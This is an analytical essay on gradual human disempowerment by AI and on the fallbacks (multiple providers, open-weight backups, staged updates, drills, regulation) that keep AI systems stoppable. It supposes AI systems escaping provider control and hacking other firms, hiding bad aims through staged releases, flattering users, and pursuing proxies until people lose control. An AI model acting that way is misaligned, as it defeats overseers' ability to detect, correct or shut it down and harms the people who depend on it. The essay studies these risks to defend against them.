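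Christiano told Filan that people could not take the work back from AI because they would have no comparable alternative and might not know whether they needed one. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives her subordinates instructions, but somehow nothing happens, and she can never find out whom to hold responsible.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines several technology companies selling software that automates management. Businesses that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

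The web of companies sells people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to challenge under competition law that focuses on consumer welfare. Even company boards cannot tell whether their firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The machines eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

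Critch gives three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one, and engineers do in another. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments find that they could shut down the web of companies only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them. All three end the same way because competition replaces whoever falls behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing or stopping a single AI system would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome.

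Christiano doubted that a company would end up producing for the sake of producing if its AI did what the shareholders wanted. He said an automated chief executive could compete as hard as any other and still pay out the profits, or warn the board about where things were heading. Critch replied that boards would tell their AI chief executives to stop consulting them, because meetings slow a company down. Each board would wish the others would agree to go slower, but they would fail to reach an agreement. He also thought that small departures from what people want add up. For example, if each of 1,000 successive changes preserved 99.9% of what a board cared about, only 37% would be left.

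Critch's reply explains how a board could lose touch with its company, but not fully why an AI that still cared somewhat about people would let them run out of water. The story needs that step to end in extinction.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger remains even if each AI system does what its user asks. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so companies need people as both workers and customers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order.

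AI could weaken all these needs at once. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly, and it would have less to fear from protests if its security forces were automated.

Using one institution to protect people from another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue.

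The early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before automation is complete. People might stay rich for a long time while their share of economic power shrank. At the extreme, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

### Whether any of this needs a central provider

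The three accounts differ most in whether the AI itself has to be misaligned.

| | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want | Companies compete to produce | Institutions stop needing people |
| Must AI systems be misaligned? | Yes | Slightly, and more so over time | No |
| Outcome | People lose their influence over the future | People die out | People lose their influence, and possibly the means to live |

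None of them needs a central provider. Critch's story has several competing providers, and adding more would not weaken the pressure on their customers.

A central provider would make AI easier to stop, both because it controls the servers and because the companies that use it would all lose AI together. A company that gives up AI on its own loses customers to its rivals, but if a government suspends the one model that every insurer in the country uses, they all slow down and none gains on the others. The third premise would then not hold within the country, though foreign insurers would still benefit. However, all the harm would come at once, and many worried customers would support the provider in arguing against the suspension.

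Competition might also produce a central provider. One commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that AI-run companies could merge more easily than human-run ones, because AI systems can adopt the same aims. Some countries might ban such mergers, while others might let one AI run their whole economy to get ahead. Christiano thought this would make his scenario worse but wasn't a necessary part of it.

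### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The second premise is the easiest to test, and some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors got worse without AI after using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for that six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

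A Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
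|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on, so the Polish doctors may have got used to searching less carefully. If so, an outage would be most dangerous at the start, before old habits returned.

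Both studies also have weaknesses. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, or the season may have affected the results. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI, and all were still gaining experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

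More importantly, all these doctors still did the examination themselves, with software that only pointed things out. The argument for gradual loss is about people who stop doing the work. Airline pilots are a closer example, because they leave much of the flying to an autopilot. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the aircraft, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, which AI also takes over, such as keeping track of their position without the map display.

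The clearest evidence about programmers concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to use a code library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant had not made people significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The study covered only one short session, and it does not show experienced programmers losing skills they already had. METR's finding that many developers refuse to work without AI does not show this either, because they may still be able to do so.

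Working with AI can also teach people something, as it apparently did for the customer-support staff in the research that Wu cites.

So the second premise is plausible, but existing experts may lose less than it suggests. The bigger problem may be newcomers who never learn, in which case the ability would disappear only as fast as the workforce turns over. AI could move faster than that. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that only one to five years might pass between AI doubling people's productivity and AI making human labour obsolete. After five years, most of the people who used to do the work would still be around, but they would lack the offices, software and colleagues they used to do it with.

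### Harder to leave than to enter

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, April 2026) models how lost skill could affect financial markets. The model combines three effects. AI systems make similar errors, so funds that use them trade alike. Prices then affect the underlying businesses. A company whose shares fall may find it harder to borrow, so a mistaken prediction can partly come true. Fund managers who rely on AI also get worse at judging investments themselves.

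The first two effects determine how dangerous the market is:

r = φρβ/λ, and extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r)

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their information is, β is how strongly prices affect the underlying businesses, and λ is how far a trade moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

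The third effect makes the situation hard to reverse. Suppose a manager's own judgement earns 5% a year and AI earns 4%, but she risks her job if she does badly after ignoring the AI that everyone else uses. She switches to AI if avoiding that risk is worth more than one percentage point to her. After some years of relying on AI, her own judgement would earn only 4.5%. She will now switch back only if avoiding the risk is worth less than half a point to her. If it is worth 0.7 points, she would never have adopted AI in the first place, but she will now keep using it.

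Reducing the use of AI therefore doesn't return the market to its earlier state, because the people who take over are worse at the job than they used to be. Meng and Chen prove that, within the class of models they study, this trap cannot exist if people's abilities and circumstances stay fixed. Forgetting could cause it, but so could anything else that makes the alternative to AI worse over time, such as a reorganisation that leaves nobody to run the old procedures. In their simulation, the market took about 8 years to become dependent on AI and more than 15 to recover.

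This argument is theoretical. Meng and Chen found that large US funds' investments became slightly more alike between 2013 and 2022, and they inferred reliance on AI from the wording of company documents. They did not test anyone's skill, and funds can hold the same shares without their managers having lost any skill.

The simulation's rate of forgetting also looks too fast. If a manager relies on AI completely, the variance of her errors grows by 2% per step. The simulation covers about 20 years in 5,040 steps, so a step is roughly one trading day. At that rate, the variance would double in seven weeks. The Norwegian doctors showed no decline nearly this fast after months of using AI, though they never relied on it completely. A slower rate would probably still lead to a trap, but the trap would take longer to form, giving people more time to notice.

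### Electricity, required fallbacks and the halts of 2026

People can control something they cannot do without, as long as they can change how it works. Rich countries depend on electricity at least as much as this argument says they will depend on AI. Factories that kept their steam engines lost to those that electrified, hardly anyone can now run a hospital without power, and no government could accept the consequences of switching off the grid. Yet governments still regulate electricity prices, break up power companies and close power stations.

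This is a good objection to the four premises on their own, since they would all have been true of electricity. It is weaker once AI is making decisions. Anyone can see whether the lights are on, but correcting an AI that advises ministers requires someone who can recognise bad advice, and people may have lost that skill. Kulveit and colleagues would add that earlier technologies left people with other work to do, so companies and governments still needed them. The objection still mostly holds where results are easy to check, as with deliveries or harvests.

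Regulators could also require companies to keep a fallback. If every insurer has to employ trained claims handlers, none can gain an advantage by dropping them. Airlines pay for two pilots and banks hold extra capital under similar rules. Critch expects countries with looser rules to attract the most automated companies, forcing stricter countries to relax theirs or fall behind. The strength of that pressure depends on how much the rules cost. A fallback for essential services that cost 1% of national output would set a country back by less than a typical year's growth. Giving up an AI that had doubled output would cut output in half. A government could therefore afford to preserve the ability to stop using AI long after it had become very reluctant to stop.

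In 2026, the US government forced Fable 5 offline and OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models, both amid intense competition. This is evidence against the view that stopping AI systems is already too disruptive to attempt. But the argument is that stopping becomes more disruptive over time, and neither halt is known to have taken away a model that businesses had come to depend on.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. That assumption matters most for the late stages, in which AI does nearly all mental work better than people. The early stages require much less progress. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, insurers could still spend the next ten years handing claims decisions to existing models while the people who used to make those decisions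 retired.

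## Which safeguards cover which failures, and whether more providers help

A government that wants to remain able to stop using AI has to decide which fallbacks are worth paying for. It also has to take a side in a long-running argument about whether an economy is safer when many organisations run their own AI or when a few companies run it for everyone.

### The dispute over centralisation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for making AI less centralised in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), an essay on why Meta published its models' weights. He wrote that many organisations do not want a provider to be able to change their model, alter the terms or stop serving them. He also thought open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, since it earned its money from advertising and lost little by giving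 models away. But the Fable 5 suspension and OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor suggest the risk is real.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the leaders of a company or country could use exclusive access to very capable AI to seize power. Those leaders could also secretly train loyalty to themselves into the systems that everyone else relies on. If a country's army, police and ministries all used one model, a plotter would need to corrupt only one training process.

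The case for central control starts from the possibility that the model itself is dangerous. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models may be too risky to publish, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away and the developer cannot make users install a fix. They accept that openness has many benefits and look for other ways to get them, such as giving researchers special access to models that stay on the developer's servers. A provider that keeps the weights can also monitor how people use the model, refuse suspicious requests and, if necessary, switch it off.

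Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defend open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, partly because they reduce monoculture and market concentration. They agree that nobody can withdraw or monitor a published model. But they want critics to show how much harm such a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, and they found that most misuse research had not shown this. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it is a weaker defence of publishing a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding software flaws than anything before it.

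The dispute mixes two separate choices: how many companies develop leading models, and whether they publish the weights. Five competing providers could all keep their weights private, and each could still patch or recall its own model. Once a provider publishes its weights, nobody can stop every copy. With five private providers, the risk of a dangerous model depends heavily on the least careful one.

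### When five providers are safer than one

Suppose each of five providers has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With a single provider, both chances are 5%.

An insurer that needs just one working model is far safer with five providers than with one, if it can switch between them. But some failures at a single company hurt everyone, such as when a provider trains a model that escapes the provider's control and breaks into other companies' systems. With failures like this, five providers are more than four times as likely as one to cause a disaster.

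Shared causes pull the two chances together:

| Where each provider's 5% risk comes from | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Half from a separate cause, half from a shared one | 2.5% | 14% |
| One shared cause | 5% | 5% |

So a shared cause makes backups less useful, but it also leaves fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. The calculation assumes that each provider is as careful as a sole provider would be. If competition made all five hurry and raised each one's risk to 8%, the chance of at least one failure would be 34%.

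Many failures fall between these extremes. A bad update at one of five equal providers reaches a fifth of the customers. If harm is proportional to the number of customers affected, five providers cause the same average total harm as one, because failures are five times as frequent but each is a fifth as large. If harm grows with the square of that number, each failure does a twenty-fifth of the harm, and the average total falls by four-fifths. Outages probably behave more like the second case, since a firm that loses its AI can rely on competitors and suppliers that still have theirs. More providers should therefore reduce the harm from outages even for customers who cannot switch.

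### Switching to another provider

To switch quickly, a firm needs software that works with more than one model. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) recommends putting an interface between a firm's applications and the model, so that engineers can change models without rewriting each application. He also advises firms that may need to switch providers to avoid features that only one provider offers. The interface can switch automatically, for instance by sending a claim to the second provider if the first has not answered within 20 seconds.

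The second model still has to do the job properly. Instructions that an insurer has refined on one model may work less well on another, and a bank may need weeks of testing before it can approve a replacement. Adapting the instructions and testing the replacement only help if the firm does both before the first model fails.

A connection that nobody uses can also break without anyone noticing. Form3, a company that processes payments for banks, avoids this by running its services on several clouds at once. According to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, Form3's chief legal officer said this is meant to keep payments moving when one cloud provider has trouble. An insurer could do something similar by sending 5% of its claims to a second AI provider every day. It would know that the connection worked, and its staff would learn how the second model differs. A growing divergence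 between the two models' decisions might also expose a silent fault in one of them. The second provider would still need enough capacity to take the other 95% of claims during an outage.

Switching providers works well against one provider's own outages and business decisions. It helps less with failures that providers share, and when a tenth of downtime has a common cause, adding a third provider helps very little beyond a second. Switching does not help against an order that covers all the providers, and automatic switching does not respond to wrong answers.

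Wraight reports that 81% of respondents to the UK survey relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the AI systems they buy. A contract may help an insurer get some of its money back after an outage, but it will not help the insurer settle claims during the outage.

### A model on the firm's own machines

Nobody can withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded, so an open-weight fallback is the best protection against a provider deciding to cut off access, and one of the best against a foreign government doing so. The firm's own government could still ban use of the model, but it would have to find the machines running it to enforce the ban.

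Open-weight models are better than many people assume. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best ones were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap holds for real work as well as test scores, an insurer could have used an open model in May for almost anything it had been doing with the best commercial model in January. A fallback also only needs to be good enough to keep essential work going.

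Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the economy than for a single firm. An insurer that handles 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day, with 10,000 tokens of reading and writing per claim, needs to process about 350 tokens a second. One server with eight high-end AI chips can probably manage that, for several hundred thousand dollars. If the insurer plans to rent a server only when it needs one, it may have to compete with every other insurer for the same machines. Sharing a server with competitors has the same drawback, since they are likely to need it on the same day.

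A firm that runs its own model must also monitor it and fix its weaknesses, which a provider would otherwise do. An attack on the main model may succeed on the fallback too, especially if developers trained one on the other's outputs. New open models come from companies that could stop publishing them, and the fallback would then slowly become outdated.

If a commercial model turns out to have dangerous hacking abilities, its provider can restrict it, but an open-weight model with similar abilities may appear about four months later. On that estimate, central control gives defenders some time to fix their software but does not keep the ability out of circulation for good. They would have longer if governments or developers held back the most capable open models. Businesses could then keep older open models as fallbacks, which would also be safer because a less capable model is probably worse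 at hiding bad aims. This compromise would not satisfy a country that fears losing access to the most capable models, for example because it relies on them for cyber defence.

### Releasing updates in stages

A provider can release a new version to a small share of its customers, compare the results with those of the old version, and then extend the release in steps. If a fault takes two days to notice, a version running on 1% of requests during that time does a hundredth of the damage it would have done on all of them. The provider has to keep the old version ready so that it can switch back at once.

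Trying a new version on a small share of requests works best for faults that are frequent and easy to recognise. If a provider serves a million requests a day and tries the new version on 1% of them, a fault that affects one request in a hundred will appear about 100 times on the first day. A fault that affects one request in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing that day, but would occur about once a day after the full release. A trial would also miss a hidden trigger set for a date after the trial ended. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o got through a small trial because the users in the trial liked it.

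When an update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using, each day of testing leaves the remaining customers exposed. It makes sense to release a security fix faster than a change in the model's manner, even though updates to security products can also be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was.

Customers can also protect themselves by staying on a fixed version of a model, for as long as the provider offers it, until they have tested the next one. They still need a way to notice faults that get through. Shelby compares a model that keeps answering while its answers get worse to what engineers call a grey failure, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. UK financial firms already have to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, but they usually set this as a length of downtime. Shelby wants them to set limits for correctness too. For example, an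 insurer might treat its claims agent as failed and hand the work back to people once 8% of its decisions are wrong.

An insurer can check the model by giving it the same 200 old claims every morning and comparing its answers with ones known to be right. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% would mean only about four extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. But because the claims stay the same, the insurer can also count how many answers change overnight. If the model normally changes two and one morning changes 15, the provider has probably altered something. The test will miss faults that affect only new kinds of claim, and Shelby concedes that firms find this kind of monitoring much harder when they reach a model through someone else's interface.

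### People who can still do the work

Trained people can take over from AI whatever the reason it stopped. But they are expensive and slow, so they are a better fallback for an insurer that can take a few days than for a card network that has to check each payment within a second.

Shelby sorts AI uses by how much they matter and by what could replace them. Another model could take over some uses, the firm could do others more slowly by hand or with simple fixed rules, and a few have no replacement. He gives the example of a bank that replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. If the bank keeps the rules up to date, it has a crude fallback, but if it scraps them, it makes itself dependent on the model for a service it cannot suspend. Shelby asks firms to admit such choices openly, though his framework rests on reasoning, not on measurements of how well firms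 cope.

He also argues that a firm has a fallback only if it employs enough people who can still do the work without the AI, and they practise doing it. In another of his examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre that could handle the volume if the assistant failed. This fallback works until someone sees that the call centre has little to do and cuts its staff.

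Reliability engineers have a formula for backup equipment that stands idle. If hidden faults arise λ times a year on average, and someone tests the equipment every T years and repairs whatever is wrong, then

share of time the backup is broken ≈ λT/2

The same reasoning applies to a claims team. Its fallback might stop working because the only person who understands the old software leaves, or because a reorganisation removes the team's access to customer records. If something like this happens once every two years on average, the formula gives a 25% chance that the fallback will not work when needed with yearly drills, and a 6% chance with quarterly ones. (The exact figure for yearly drills is 21%, since the approximation is less accurate for long gaps.) After five years without a drill, the chance is 92%.

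In a realistic drill, one office would switch off its AI for a day and count how many claims the staff could decide. Four drills a year would take up less than 2% of working days. However, a one-day drill will not show whether the staff or their suppliers could keep going for a month.

The FCA now expects some of this from financial firms. In examples of good and poor practice published on 19 October 2026, it asks them to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. It also wants them to report significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports should help reveal the rarest faults, since 100 insurers that each see one strange decision could discover that they all saw the same one.

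### Spare computing capacity

Backups fail when everybody moves to them at once, so somebody has to own chips that are not fully in use. A provider has little reason to do this voluntarily, because it pays for the idle chips while its rivals' customers get much of the benefit. Regulators could require a reserve.

The reserve can do other work until it is needed. AI companies use many of their chips to train and test new models, and they can interrupt that work. If a provider normally devotes half its chips to research, pausing that research would roughly double the requests it could serve. Engineers would first have to load the right model onto those chips and connect them to customer traffic, which they should practise in advance. Some training clusters may also be unsuitable for serving customers quickly.

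When capacity still runs short, someone has to decide whose requests to serve first. A provider that sells priority to the highest bidder might serve a hedge fund before a hospital. Agreeing the order beforehand costs little and would let a given reserve cover more of the urgent needs, because a hospital's urgent requests are a small part of the total.

Spare chips help only if the original failure doesn't affect them. A reserve in the same building, or on the same faulty network, fails too. A reserve also doesn't protect against wrong answers, though customers can switch to it once they notice the errors.

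### Different models or different rules

Leading models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them should help. Suppose an insurer sends every claim to three models and follows the majority. If each model is wrong on 5% of claims and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. If 3% of claims mislead all three and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 3.1%, so the insurer pays three times as much as it would for one model and removes less than half of the mistakes.

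It may be better to vary what firms do with a model's answers. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents form opinions about 20 large American companies, choose investments and apply automatic safety rules. Some agents sell shares when the market becomes more volatile, and others halve their client's exposure after a 15% loss. At the start, one provider supplies about 80% of the agents. When the agents managed a twentieth of the market, their own trading pushed it down by about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

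| Change | Size of the worst falls caused by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| A lot of random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading when it gets heavy | 35% smaller |
| Different safety rules for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

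The number of providers made no difference because agents usually sell one share to buy another they prefer. Agents with similar opinions therefore concentrated their money in the same companies without pushing down the whole market. The market fell when the safety rules made many agents cut their shareholdings at the same time, whichever model they used.

Adding providers would not have made the agents' opinions very independent either. Kohli estimates how many truly independent investors would behave like the whole crowd of clients:

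effective number = 1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from clients' own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 40%. A share ρ of the rest is common to all models, and Kohli takes its value, 48%, from Ross and colleagues. H is market concentration, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which is 0.66 for consumer chatbots. The result is 2.0, however many clients there are. With infinitely many equal providers, H would be zero and the result would be only 3.5.

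Having more providers helped when one of them was compromised. False information lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. But ten providers are also ten targets, so if each were equally likely to be compromised, the average harm over many years would not be lower, though it would be spread over smaller falls, which a market can absorb more easily. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones, and the three changes to trading roughly halved that fall.

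Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The other investors appear only as a formula for how prices respond to trades, so nobody in the simulation researches which assets are underpriced. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The mechanism is more believable because it has happened before. In October 1987, many institutions used similar formulas to sell as prices fell, and their selling made the crash worse.

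The same idea could apply outside finance. If every supermarket's AI orders extra food as soon as stocks fall below ten days' supply, a small shortage could set off a rush, even if the supermarkets use different models. Varying the threshold between supermarkets would spread the orders out. However, each firm will want the threshold that suits it best, so a regulator or trade association may need to arrange this.

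### What regulators can do

Since January 2025, UK regulators have been able to supervise suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury designates these suppliers as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' advice, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee them jointly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

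None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but the Treasury chose them because they are the largest cloud suppliers to UK finance. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* explains that the Treasury designates particular legal entities. A model that a bank uses through one of these three companies' clouds would fall under the rules only if it were part of a service that the regulators treat as systemic.

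In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. She added that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though this could change rapidly (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as the technology spreads, according to Mondaq.

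The October survey gives some support to both positions. Outside suppliers now provide more than half of the AI systems that firms rate as most important, which supports the committee's position. On the other side, few firms let agents work with little human involvement, so a failure at OpenAI would probably slow most banks down without stopping them. But gathering evidence for a designation takes time. The first four designations took effect 18 months after the regime began, and a bank could hand a lot of work to agents in that time.

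Designation lets regulators demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would cope with a failure, and make and enforce rules for it, according to The National Law Review. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

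A regulator could therefore make a designated AI provider show how it would recover from losing a data centre, but could not overrule an American export order. It would not normally check whether the model gives good answers or has the aims its developer intended, except where this affects continuity of service. Hospitals and supermarkets that use the same provider might benefit from any improvements the provider makes, although the rules are not designed to protect them.

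The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for computing services. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish List Of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify the most important suppliers, based on what they support and how easily firms could replace them. In November 2025 they designated 19 as critical. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, and none of the eight is a specialist AI developer.

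The registers may be as useful as the oversight, because a regulator with every firm's register can count how many insurers share a supplier, which a single insurer cannot see. But counting suppliers will not reveal every danger. In 240 randomly varied versions of Kohli's market, provider concentration did not help predict how bad the worst falls would be, while an index based mainly on the agents' combined trading explained 56% of the variation in those falls. Kohli shows that trading platforms could report the totals used in the index without revealing any client's trades.

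Another option is to regulate the models directly. Sheldon Mills of the FCA said in July 2026 that general-purpose models influence people's financial decisions, so the UK should review whether they need regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). But Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, told the Treasury Committee in October that the FCA was not seeking new powers over AI at this stage. The influence Mills described would be a reason to examine the quality of a model's advice, which the rules for critical suppliers largely don't cover.

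### Keeping the off switch usable

Most of these safeguards offer little direct protection against a misaligned model. A second provider may have trained its model in much the same way, and a misaligned model may behave well throughout a staged release. The main defence is to notice the problem and switch the model off, which is easier when only a few providers hold the weights.

Fallbacks help here indirectly by making it cheaper to switch a model off. Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm and recalling it would cost customers $10 billion. A government should then recall it only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If fallbacks reduce the cost to $1 billion, the threshold falls to 1%. Early evidence of misalignment is likely to be weak and disputed, so the lower threshold could decide whether a government acts in time. Ordinary preparation for outages, such as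 drills and spare servers, therefore also makes it easier to recall a dangerous model, even if companies pay for it only to avoid lost sales.

An economy can therefore combine central control with widespread fallbacks, as long as the fallbacks are not dangerous. It could keep its most capable models on a few providers' servers, where someone can stop them, and rely on older open models and trained people if someone does. It would still be exposed to whoever controls those servers, and the fallbacks would help only once someone noticed they were needed.

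The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that firms have tested each safeguard. "Corruption" covers both faulty updates and deliberate tampering.

| Safeguard | Outage | Withdrawal | Shared error | Corruption | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching providers | Strong, unless the cause is shared | Strong against one company, weak against a government | Weak | Good once someone notices | Weak |
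| Open-weight model on own machines | Strong | Strong | Weak | Good, unless it has the same weakness | Mixed: a fallback during a recall, but nobody can recall it |
| Staged updates | Good when an update is the cause | None | Weak | Good against frequent, visible faults | Weak |
| Trained people and drills | Strong for work that can wait | Strong for work that can wait | Good if people check the answers | Good once someone notices | Good: makes a shutdown affordable |
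| Spare computing capacity | Strong against overload | Some: rivals can take more customers | None | Some: customers can move | Little |
| Varied models | Some | Some | Weak | Good: limits how many customers one fault reaches | Mixed: fewer customers per model, more chances of a bad one |
| Varied rules for acting on answers | None | None | Good where firms' reactions add up | Some | Little |
| Central monitoring, patching and recall | None | Makes it possible | Some: one repair reaches everyone | Strong once someone notices | Strong only if someone notices in time |
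| Supervision of critical suppliers | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |
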